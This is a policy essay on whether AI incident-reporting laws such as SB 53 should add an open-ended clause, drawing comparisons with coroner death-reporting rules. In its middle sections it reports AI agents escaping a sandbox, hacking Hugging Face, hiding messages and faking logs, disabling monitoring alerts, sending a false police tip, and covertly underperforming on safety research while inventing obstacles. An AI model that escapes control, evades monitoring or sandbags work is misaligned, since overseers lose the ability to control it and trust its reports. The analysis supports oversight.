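Suppose a developer logs 10,000 anomalies in a year, reports 20 and closes the others as not reportable. If it was wrong about 1% of the closed cases, a reviewer who checked 300 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it was wrong about only 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 26%. Random checks can therefore reveal a careless developer but may miss a single concealed case. To find such a case, the reviewer would also need Smith's targeted checks, for example of every closed case involving one model version or one hospital.

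A company that controls its own log could still leave out a damaging case. The reviewer would need another source, just as a medical examiner can also hear from the dead person's family. If deployers and users could complain directly to the reviewer, the reviewer could check whether the company had logged the events they reported.

Somebody would also have to define what counts as an anomaly, and that definition would be a kind of trigger list. It could be much broader than a list of reportable incidents, because logging an anomaly takes little effort and does not commit the company to reporting it. The reviewer would then need a narrower list to decide which cases to pass to a public authority, just as medical examiners still use the doctor's list to decide which deaths to refer to the coroner.

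## How recent AI incidents fare under the lists

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. California officials later concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the attack.

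The attack fell outside the reporting duty mainly because it did too little damage. SB 53 mentions both cyberattacks by unsupervised models and loss of control, so its drafters had foreseen this kind of event, and the case does not show that a closed list misses new kinds of failure. A residual clause would cover kinds of event that the drafters left out, but it would not lower the threshold of harm.

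### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in

The public learned of the attack from the two companies. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

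Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident, which California, New York and Illinois define identically. Three of them require actual harm:

- Weights: somebody must die or suffer an injury because of unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. The attack injured nobody, so it makes no difference whether the agents reached any weights.
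- Catastrophe: the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.
- Loss of control: OpenAI had lost control of the agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but this trigger too requires a death or an injury.

That left the deception trigger. It requires deception of the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, and "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain whether each condition was met.

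An analysis written in July left open whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, has since removed much of that doubt. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to test whether the agents would deceive it.

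The hardest condition to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the attack a long way from mass casualties or $1 billion in losses. But one could reasonably argue that it met the condition, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as ways a model might cause a disaster, and these agents did both. The attack also gave people who doubted that models would do such things outside a laboratory good reason to reconsider. Careful lawyers could still disagree about whether the increase was "material". The July 2025 draft of SB 53 lacked this condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under that draft.

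In October, OpenAI reported the later discovery that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is very close to the conduct the deception trigger describes, but it too is reportable only if it shows a material increase in the risk of catastrophe.

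Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know how much risk an incident reveals until somebody has investigated it, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Coroner law avoids this problem by requiring referral when the cause of death is unknown.

State officials read the law more narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

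The state would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway, since SB 53 requires only a few basic details. The METR and Redwood investigation went much further, but on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

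### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development.

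OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of these incidents: behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Like the drafters of the registrar's list, OpenAI appears to have worked from the cases it knew. Because of the word "could", the definition doesn't require actual harm, so it would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems, because no third party would be involved. Mission Local also mentions a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The definition would cover that incident only if it put confidential information at risk.

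OpenAI may also have had commercial motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura said that competitors might be less able to absorb the cost of such rules. That is a reason to look closely at the monitoring and security requirements, but having to send the state a short report would cost a rival very little.

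Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, does not seem to have taken up the proposal, which came in the last days of the legislative session. His spokesperson did not respond when Politico asked about it. Wiener later told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill vetoed by Governor Newsom, would have covered the attack because the state had several ways to trigger the bill's provisions. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill as well.

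No amendment to the incident list appears to have followed by early December 2026. In September OpenAI backed four other California bills, on biological threats, independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and children's use of companion chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. None seems to concern the list. The federal FRONTIER bill would go further than OpenAI's proposal. It has four triggers, three of which require no harm, and a 72-hour deadline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

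### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Its title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so the state could still rely on SB 53. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

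OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

The case shows that a state can investigate an incident that its reporting law does not cover, though more slowly. California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, more than ten weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, whereas SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report. Bonta complains that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. But the investigation did lead OpenAI to acknowledge more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27.

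### Three more cases

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

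In November OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described how GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when presented with it as research into making models more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

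The last case is the death of a teenager, Adam Raine. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided him to suicide. California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the death avoidable and said that OpenAI needed to analyse how it had happened, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A serious allegation is enough here, because a reporting duty normally applies well before a court decides what caused a death.

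### The four cases under three lists

The table applies each law as if it had covered the model and been in force at the time, so it tests only the reporting triggers. The open-ended list is the illustrative clause modelled on the 2019 death regulations. It covers listed serious harms, other equally serious harms, and unexplained events that caused such harm or could readily have done so.

| Incident | SB 53 | EU definition of a serious incident | Illustrative open-ended list |
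|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable, as an unexplained event |
| False tip to the police | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Covert underperformance | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Death after chatbot conversations | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Reportable |

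**Attack on Hugging Face.** The attack could plausibly meet the EU definition only as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data. The five datasets would have to contain personal data, and the European Commission's draft guidance would require the interference with those rights to be significant and large-scale. The Code of Practice is more likely to apply, because its item on serious cybersecurity breaches does not require harm and the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

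Under the open-ended list, the residual clause probably doesn't apply, because access to five datasets is hard to equate with a serious injury. The clause on unexplained events is more likely to apply. The agents had shown that they could break into another company's computers, and it was partly luck that they wanted only test answers. OpenAI knew within days what the agents were looking for, but it took longer than the ten days the clause allows to explain why hundreds of them had cooperated in an attack and what would stop them doing it again.

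However, if OpenAI had explained everything within a week, it would have had no duty to report. Under coroner law, a doctor who works out how someone died must still report the death if it was unnatural. The illustrative list has no equivalent trigger for a near miss that the developer fully understands.

**False tip to the police.** SB 53 does not apply because the incident injured nobody and came nowhere near showing a greater risk of catastrophe. The law's deception trigger also concerns deception of the developer, and any deception here was aimed mainly at the police. The EU definition might apply if a false tip led the police to violate an innocent person's rights, but this tip was marked as spam and is unlikely to have done so.

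Under the open-ended list, reporting depends on whether the tip could readily have caused serious harm. It might have led to a wrongful arrest, and marking it as spam could count as the intervention that prevented one. But detectives would normally check an anonymous claim before arresting anybody, so avoiding an arrest did not depend on luck alone. The police had good reason to want to know about the tip sooner, but a list of serious incidents is a poor way to ensure that. A simple duty to notify any organisation an AI system contacts by mistake would suit the case better.

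**Covert underperformance.** The deception trigger in SB 53 is again the closest match. The model concealed its poor work from OpenAI, but it is unclear whether this subverted the company's "controls or monitoring". Safety research helps to produce future controls, but an unfinished research task is not itself a control. OpenAI might also argue that its matched tasks were a test designed to provoke the behaviour, in which case only what staff saw in ordinary work would count. Finally, someone would have to decide whether the behaviour had materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that quietly weakens research on controlling later models could increase that risk in time, but the figures alone are not enough to establish this.

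The EU definition does not apply, because the behaviour led to none of the listed harms. Under the open-ended list, OpenAI's failure to find the exact cause would satisfy one of the two conditions in the clause on unexplained events. The other condition is that the event did serious harm or could readily have done so. Poor research might lead to a weak safeguard, which might fail years later, but such harm is too remote for the event to count as a near miss.

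**Death after chatbot conversations.** SB 53 would require a report if the death resulted from "loss of control", which the statute does not define. On the more natural reading, the company kept control, because the chatbot was answering a customer through the company's own product and the company could have changed or withdrawn it at any time. A lawyer could still argue that a developer has lost control of a model that ignores its safety training.

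The EU definition covers deaths that an AI system causes only indirectly. Causation is hard to prove because a suicide usually has several causes, and a company could argue that the death would have happened anyway. But Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a link, and the Code of Practice only a reasonable suspicion. If the records showed conversations like those the lawsuit alleges, it would be hard to rule out a link.

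The open-ended list has the lowest threshold, since the developer must report if it has reasonable cause to suspect that its system contributed more than trivially to the death. In England and Wales, a doctor would have to notify the coroner of such a death anyway, because the doctor's list names self-harm as a cause. But the coroner might not learn about the chatbot unless the family or the police found the conversations.

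### Three reasons for a miss

An incident can fall outside a reporting law for at least three reasons: the list does not name that kind of event, the harm is below the threshold, or the law does not cover the model. A residual clause solves only the first problem.

The Raine case is the clearest example of an incident type missing from the list, at least in California. One death is enough harm for SB 53's loss-of-control trigger, but none of the four triggers covers a death that follows ordinary use of a chatbot. A residual clause covering other events that cause death or injury would have filled this gap. The gap was foreseeable, since Bonta discussed the case publicly on 23 September 2025, six days before SB 53 became law. Legislators left such deaths off the list because SB 53 was about catastrophic risk.

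The attack on Hugging Face did not cause the harm required for reporting. California could have made it reportable by removing the injury condition from the loss-of-control trigger, without adding a new kind of event. Arnold and Llerena recommend removing this condition for both loss of control and the theft of model weights. They argue that a short report places little burden on a company, so the law can require one for a wide range of events and keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

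A trigger with general enough wording can cover cases its drafters never pictured, as "unnatural" does in the coroner lists. "Loss of control" would likewise have covered the attack by hundreds of cooperating agents, had the trigger not also required injury. Some may object that the phrase is too general to describe a new kind of event, but the trigger only has to cover the event.

Covert underperformance is the best example of a new kind of failure, but a residual clause would probably not have made it reportable, because it did no immediate harm. The false tip was also an unlisted kind of event that did very little harm. To make such incidents reportable, a legislature would have to add a trigger that does not depend on harm, such as any case in which a model deliberately conceals poor work from its developer.

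The table leaves out incidents that SB 53 misses because of its scope. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below the law's computing threshold. A model still in training may not have reached that threshold yet, which gives OpenAI's proposal on training some practical value. The Raine case fell outside SB 53 because the reporting duty did not begin until January 2026. A residual clause cannot help in any of these cases, because it adds events only for models and dates that the law already covers.

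### How common each kind of miss is

Four cases cannot show how often each problem occurs. All four are well known, and in three the developer chose to publish what had happened. Incidents that companies kept private could follow a very different pattern.

OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control are a better starting point, because they come from the company's internal records. Its 27 public disclosures amount to at most about a third of them. If none of the 80 injured anybody, the injury condition alone was enough to exclude them all from the loss-of-control trigger, and a residual clause for serious harm would have made few or none of them reportable. Some may be trivial and a few may resemble the attack on Hugging Face, but the state cannot yet sort them because, according to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

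To count the incidents the lists miss because of the harm threshold, an independent reviewer would need a developer's full incident log for a fixed period, including cases the developer had closed as minor. The reviewer could apply the existing triggers with and without the harm conditions and count how many more incidents qualify without them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, so the count would need repeating.

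To find kinds of event that the lists omit, researchers would need to start from serious harm, because developers may not log such cases as safety incidents. Researchers could collect deaths, injuries and large losses from lawsuits, inquests, hospital records and complaints, and identify those in which an AI system probably played a part. They could then estimate how much a residual clause could add from the share of these cases that met a law's harm threshold but matched none of its triggers. The estimate would probably be too low, since families and doctors often do not know that the person had been using an AI system.

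Some incidents are missed because the law doesn't cover the model involved. Assessing these misses requires information about the model, above all how much computing power was used to train it, which developers rarely publish. California's Department of Technology could ask companies for this figure, for use in its annual review of the frontier-model definition, whenever a serious incident involves a model they say is too small for the law to cover.

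## Whether people comply with duties that call for judgement

A residual clause achieves little if the people applying it do not recognise the cases it covers. Critics of open-ended duties fear that people will miss serious cases because the wording is vague, and that they will report trivial ones to protect themselves. Death reporting has produced both errors. *When is a Death Reportable?* (2017), an article from the Australian medical insurer MDA National, describes concern in South Australia that year about patient deaths that doctors had not reported, and a complaint by the State Coroner of New South Wales about too many reports of natural deaths. The two states define reportable deaths differently, so these complaints do not prove that one list caused both errors.

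### How well doctors recognise reportable deaths

Start and colleagues (1993), in *Clinician and the Coronial System*, sent 16 invented case histories to 200 doctors at a large teaching hospital. Fourteen of the cases contained a clear reason to refer the death to the coroner, so a doctor who referred all 16 would have been right about 14. The doctors judged an average of 9.11 cases correctly, or 57%, with scores ranging from 3 to 14. Senior doctors did no better than junior ones.

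*The Coroner in England and Wales*, a doctoral thesis that reviews this research (Mclean, 2015), reports that only 135 of the 200 doctors replied. They had the most difficulty with accidents and deaths associated with medical treatment. Some were unsure whether they had to refer accidents that were not suspicious.

Later surveys had similar results. In Sheffield in 1995, only six of 196 general practitioners recognised every reportable death in a test with 12 cases. In a survey published in 2003, 148 directors of intensive care units judged a median of 8 out of 12 cases correctly, and 68 coroners judged a median of 11 correctly.

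Start and colleagues also tested four senior members of the local coroner's office, who all scored 16 out of 16. The rules were therefore clear enough for people who applied them every day. A large AI developer could employ specialists to decide what to report, who might do better than busy doctors. But if the company has a reportable incident only once every few years, its specialists will get little practice.

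Coroners disagree about borderline deaths. Mclean describes a study from 2000 in which 64 coroners gave verdicts on 16 difficult cases, such as deaths that involved both an injury and a natural disease. Only two of the cases drew the same verdict from more than 80% of the coroners. The coroners did not judge whether a doctor should have referred each death, but the two questions overlap because a doctor has to consider whether a death might be unnatural. It makes little sense to calculate a doctor's error rate on cases where coroners cannot agree.

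All these British studies predate October 2019, when doctors in England and Wales first had a statutory duty to notify the coroner, so they measured how well doctors knew the guidance and local practice of the time. Doctors in Victoria, Australia, already had a statutory duty, and they missed reportable deaths too.

### Reportable deaths that nobody reported

Since 2003, clerks at Victoria's death registry have checked death certificates for words such as "fracture", "fall" and "overdose". They send certificates containing these words to the coroner, who screens them with a forensic doctor. If a death seems to need investigation, medical reviewers examine the patient's records.

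*Non-reporting of reportable deaths to the coroner* (Neate, Bugeja and colleagues, 2013) examined the 656 deaths that the registry referred between July 2010 and June 2011. Doctors should have reported 320 of them (49%). This was equivalent to 6.6% of the 4,857 deaths reported to the coroner that year, according to *Uncertainty about which deaths are reportable is complicated by jurisdictional differences*, a commentary in the same journal. Most of the 320 were people aged 80 or over who had died in hospital, and 190 of the deaths involved fractures. A typical case was a broken hip followed by pneumonia.

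Victoria's law expressly covers deaths that result directly or indirectly from an accident or injury, so these doctors had missed a listed cause. In most cases they had written the injury on the certificate. The commentary takes this as a sign that they misunderstood the law rather than tried to evade it.

Some of the likely reasons doctors fail to report deaths emerged at a 2012 inquest into an unreported death from a heroin overdose. Doctors can find it hard to connect an injury with a death long afterwards, especially if the patient has moved between hospitals. Some believe that only suspicious deaths are reportable. A senior colleague may also overrule a junior doctor who correctly wants to report a death.

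When the law lists falls as a reason to refer a death, doctors must still judge whether a fall contributed to a later death from pneumonia. Closed lists of AI incidents have the same weakness wherever they require a causal link. SB 53, for example, requires one between the theft of model weights and an injury.

The known errors therefore mostly involve listed causes, partly because of how researchers looked for them. The Victorian clerks could find a death only if the certificate contained one of their keywords, so they would have missed a strange death that the doctor had attributed to heart disease. The British questionnaires relied mainly on cases with a clear reason for referral. Neither method is a good test of how often doctors overlook deaths that only a residual clause would cover.

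Late detection also limited the evidence available in the Victorian system. By the time the registry referred a death, the family had already buried or cremated the body, so the reviewers had to rely on records and witness statements. The coroner changed the recorded cause in 309 of the 320 cases, ordered further investigation in 21 and held one inquest. Most of the unreported deaths therefore did not call for a public hearing, although a post-mortem examination might have shown otherwise in some cases.

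### Leaving out the word that triggers a report

A clear trigger can also tempt people to avoid setting it off. *Certification of cause of death* (1996) followed 1,274 patients admitted to hospital in Leicester with a broken hip. Within 28 days of admission, 94 had died, and the researchers obtained the certified cause of death for 92. If a certificate mentioned the fracture as a contributing cause, the registrar had to report the death and the coroner had to hold an inquest.

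The coroner held inquests into 22 of the deaths, and all 22 certificates mentioned the fracture. Only one of the other 70 did, and in that case disease had weakened the bone, so no inquest was necessary. The researchers thought a broken hip contributes significantly to most deaths within 28 days. They suspected doctors were leaving it off the certificate to avoid an inquest.

The certificates alone do not prove a motive, because a doctor who honestly thought the fracture irrelevant would also have left it out. Mclean cites more direct evidence from a 1993 survey, in which almost one in five of the doctors who replied admitted they would alter what they knew to be the true cause of death to avoid involving the coroner or causing the family more distress.

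The Leicester researchers suggested letting doctors record age-related hip fractures without an automatic inquest. On this view, the prospect of an inquest discouraged honest reporting, and clearer wording would not have changed that. AI developers could respond similarly to an unwelcome procedure. For example, an engineer who knows that writing "loss of control" in the incident log will involve lawyers could write "unexpected behaviour" instead.

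### Too many reports

People in England and Wales reported 227,984 deaths to coroners in 2013, about 45% of all registered deaths. Mclean calculates that only about 10% of the reported deaths proved unnatural. In 56% of cases there was neither a post-mortem nor an inquest. Many of these reports were still correct, because an unexplained death should go to the coroner.

Plain factual triggers accounted for some of the unproductive reports. One aim of the 2024 reforms was to reduce referrals made only because no doctor was available to certify the cause of death, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026). Until April 2017, people also had to report every death under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, even if it was plainly natural. The safeguards cover patients and care home residents who cannot consent to restrictions on their freedom. Reports fell by 9,100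 between 2017 and 2018, mainly because this requirement had ended, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners Statistics Annual 2018* (2019). The trigger was easy to apply, but it brought in thousands of cases that coroners did not need to see.

Between 2001 and 2010, the share of deaths reported to the coroner also varied by area, from 12% in Stamford to 87% in Plymouth and South West Devon. Areas with high rates tended to keep them. Deprivation explained only about 16% of the variation. Mclean also found that coroners in high-reporting areas ordered post-mortem examinations in a smaller share of cases, which suggests that the extra cases were mostly straightforward.

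Doctors' differing judgements may explain part of this variation, but doctors also worked from different lists. *Local variations in reporting deaths to the coroner in England and Wales* (Mclean, Roach and Armitage, 2013) links the lack of formal oversight to the growth of separate local reporting regimes. For example, some coroners told doctors to report every death that occurred within 24 hours of admission to hospital, or deaths involving dementia. The Chief Coroner's *Guidance No. 31* (2019) instructed coroners to withdraw their local guides because the new national list was about to take effect.

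The national list does not seem to have made reporting uniform. In 2014 local rates ranged from 24% to 96%, according to The Conversation's *Why are so many unnatural deaths not investigated?* In 2025 they ranged from 13% to 54%, so the highest rate was still about four times the lowest. These extremes are a crude measure because the ministry counts reports by where people died but registered deaths by where they lived. An area with a large hospital can appear to have a high reporting rate because people from elsewhere die there.

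### Before and after the 2019 and 2024 changes

The table gives the national totals since 2018. They come from the bulletins already mentioned and others in the series, including the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2019* (2020) and *Coroners statistics 2021*. The totals for 2020 and 2023 are calculated from the changes reported a year later.

| Year | Deaths reported to coroners | Share of registered deaths | What changed |
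|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 220,600 | 41% | |
| 2019 | 210,900 | 40% | Doctors' statutory duty began in October |
| 2020 | 205,400 | 34% | Covid-19 pandemic |
| 2021 | 195,200 | 33% | |
| 2022 | 208,400 | 36% | |
| 2023 | 195,000 | 34% | |
| 2024 | 174,900 | 31% | Registrar's duty ended and medical examiners became compulsory in September |
| 2025 | 147,800 | 26% | First full year of the new system |

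The doctors' new duty applied for only three months of 2019, and the pandemic began soon afterwards, so the figures are little help in judging how well doctors complied. They do suggest that putting an open-ended list into law did not cause a large increase in reports. In 2022 the share of deaths reported to coroners was still four percentage points below that of 2019, although the Ministry of Justice described that year's rise as a return to pre-Covid levels. This evidence is weak, because some of the local guides that the list replaced were even broader, and hospitals had begun to use medical examiners in the meantime.

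Between 2024 and 2025, the number of deaths reported to coroners fell by 27,064, or 15%, while the number of registered deaths hardly changed. Cases with neither a post-mortem examination nor an inquest fell by 29%, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the drop. Coroners opened only 2% fewer inquests. Most of the missing reports were therefore probably cases that coroners would have closed quickly.

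Inquest results also support this. Coroners and juries recorded about 1,200 fewer conclusions of natural causes in 2025 than in 2024, but about 700 more conclusions of other kinds. However, inquests take 31 weeks on average, so some of these deaths occurred before the reforms.

NHS England's *National Medical Examiner's report for 2025* credits medical examiners with "unprecedented reductions in unnecessary or unproductive referrals". But some doctors may also be certifying deaths they cannot really explain. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, notes that guidance advises against giving "old age" as the only cause unless the doctor has seen the patient gradually decline and knows of no identifiable disease or injury that contributed to the death. A doctor who applied that guidance too loosely would also make fewer referrals, and the medical examiner might not notice.

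The coroner statistics cannot show how often doctors wrongly certify deaths as natural, because those deaths never appear in them. Random checks of certified deaths, as Smith proposed, could give an estimate. The statistics also cannot separate the effect of abolishing the registrar's list from the effects of the other reforms to death certification, which began on the same day.

### Bird strikes and pesticide poisoning

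Other industries give some idea of how much a simple trigger helps. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting systems in nine American safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

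A pilot who hits a goose does not have to decide whether the collision was serious or what caused it. The FAA can also learn about the same event in several ways. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the FAA's air traffic organisation supply 7% of the reports in the database and add details to another 7% that were also reported elsewhere. The agency can use the duplicates to fill in missing facts and check accounts against each other.

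Pesticide poisoning is much harder to recognise than a bird strike. A farm worker's nausea could also come from bad food, and someone who falls ill after eating contaminated fruit may never suspect a pesticide. Doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government agencies each hold part of the evidence. Researchers can't easily calculate a reporting rate like the one for bird strikes, because they would first need to know how many illnesses pesticides had caused.

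Most AI incidents are probably harder to recognize than bird strikes, and more like pesticide poisoning in that respect. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, there is an obvious event to report. But if an AI system gives a patient slightly wrong advice over several months, the patient's doctor may blame the disease for the harm.

American law leaves most bird-strike reporting voluntary, so the high reporting rate doesn't prove that a closed legal duty works. The absence of punishment may matter as much as the simplicity of the trigger. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, since people may keep quiet if a report could lead to a fine. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

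This is a particular problem for an open-ended duty. A developer unsure whether an event was serious might report it to an agency that only wanted to learn from it. If the report could also lead to an enforcement case, the developer might instead ask its lawyers for a reason not to report. A law could reduce the problem by protecting companies from penalties over events they report promptly.

### A worked example with assumed figures

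The studies described here each tested people under a single set of rules, so they cannot show whether people would report more of the cases they should under a closed list or an open-ended one. A researcher could test this by giving compliance staff the same 40 invented AI incidents. Experts would first agree which incidents were serious. The staff would then decide which to report, half of them using SB 53's four triggers and half using an open-ended clause.

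Until somebody does this, we can only illustrate with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that AI developers log 10,000 anomalies in a year, of which 100 are serious. A closed list covers half of the serious ones, and developers recognise 90% of those. An open-ended list covers all 100, but developers recognise only 60%, close to the average score in Start and colleagues' test. They also needlessly report 0.1% of minor anomalies under the closed list and 2% under the open-ended one.

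| | Closed list | Open-ended list |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases covered | 50 | 100 |
| Share of those recognised | 90% | 60% |
| Serious cases reported | 45 | 60 |
| Minor cases reported | 10 | 198 |
| Reports to read | 55 | 258 |
| Share of reports that are serious | 82% | 23% |

On these figures, the agency finds 15 more serious cases with the open-ended list but has to read 203 more reports. If an official needs two hours to sort each report, the total sorting time rises from about 14 working days to about 65. One person could do the sorting, though investigating the serious cases would take far longer.

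Which list catches more serious cases depends mainly on the share of those cases that the closed list covers. The open-ended list catches more only if its recognition rate is higher than the closed list's recognition rate multiplied by that share. If the recognition rates are 60% for the open-ended list and 90% for the closed list, the two catch equally many when the closed list covers two-thirds of serious cases. If the closed list covered 80%, it would catch 72% of serious cases, compared with 60% for the open-ended list.

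That comparison assumes that vague wording makes developers worse at recognising every kind of case. But an open-ended list can keep every trigger on the closed list and add a catch-all clause. In the original example, developers might still recognise 90% of the 50 named cases and only 30% of the other 50, which again makes 60 in all. Even if people applied the clause badly, adding it could reduce the number of serious cases caught only if it distracted them from the named triggers or the agency overlooked serious reports among the trivial ones.

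The agency is more likely to overlook serious reports if developers log many more minor anomalies. With 100,000 anomalies and the same 100 serious cases, the open-ended list would produce 2,058 reports, of which only 3% would be serious. The agency would need a quick way to sort them, as Victoria's registry did when it began searching certificates for keywords. It could require a short standard form stating what the system could affect and whether anyone was hurt, and have an official first read the cases that could have had the worst outcomes.

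## Who should carry the duty to report

An agency can sort only the reports it receives. Registrars in England and Wales were well placed to report deaths to the coroner because the law required somebody to register every death. They also had no stake in the coroner's decision, since they had not treated the patient and an inquest was unlikely to criticise them.

Middleton and Buist (2014), in *The Coronial Reporting of Medical-Setting Deaths*, point out that the doctor who treated the patient is best placed to judge whether a death is reportable, but is usually also the person whose work a coroner would examine. They cite an inquiry into Jayant Patel, a surgeon at Bundaberg Base Hospital in Queensland, which found that his unacceptable care had contributed to 13 deaths. All 13 were probably reportable, but only two reached the coroner.

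### The registrar's check and the registrar's hold

Besides listing the triggers for reporting, regulation 41 of *The Registration of Births and Deaths Regulations 1987* gave registrars two duties. Under paragraph (2), if a registrar had reason to believe that someone else was obliged to report a death, the registrar had to make sure that person had done so or report it personally. Paragraph (3) barred the registrar from registering a referred death until the coroner responded.

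When a prisoner died of a properly certified cancer, none of the registrar's own triggers applied, but the registrar could see that the death had happened in a prison and that the prison should have told the coroner. If the registrar rang the coroner's office and learned that the prison had already reported the death, that satisfied paragraph (2). The registration still had to wait, whether or not the prison had made its report, because paragraph (3) covered any death that the registrar knew somebody had a duty to report.

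A death could be registered only once the coroner had issued a certificate after an inquest or given notice that he or she did not intend to hold one. A coroner who ignored a report would have left the family unable to register the death. Relatives usually need proof of registration to deal with banks and pensions, so they had good reason to chase whoever was causing the delay. Pressure from relatives probably did more to enforce the list than the threat of a fine would have.

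The hold on registration worked only if the registrar knew that a death should go to the coroner. Shipman's certificates generally gave no sign of this, so registrars recorded his victims' deaths as usual. The government still kept a hold when it abolished the list, and a death can now be registered only after a medical examiner or a coroner confirms the cause.

### Laws that oblige everyone

Ontario's *Coroners Act* (1990) requires "every person who has reason to believe" that someone died from violence, negligence or any cause other than disease, or died suddenly and unexpectedly, to notify a coroner or a police officer immediately. A police officer who is notified must then tell the coroner.

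The weakness of giving everyone the duty is that each person may assume somebody else has called. Read literally, Ontario's section has no exception for deaths already reported, so ten people who watch a fatal car crash must all notify someone. Two Australian states have tried to address these problems in the wording of their laws. In Queensland, a person who learns of a reportable death must report it unless they reasonably believe that someone already has, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2025). In Victoria, the duty arises when a person has reasonable grounds to believe that nobody has reported the death, according to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The role of the coroner* (2022). A neighbour with no idea either way would have to report in Queensland, but probably not in Victoria.

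All three places also require particular people to report deaths in institutions. A Queensland care provider must report a death in care even if it believes someone else has done so. Guidance from the Coroners Court of Victoria (2018) gives the example of a psychiatrist who risks a fine for not reporting the death of an involuntary patient they were treating. In Ontario, the people who must report include those in charge of jails, mines and, since March 2024, construction projects. The person in charge of an Ontario long-term care home must report every resident's death, so they don't have to judge whether the cause makes it reportable.

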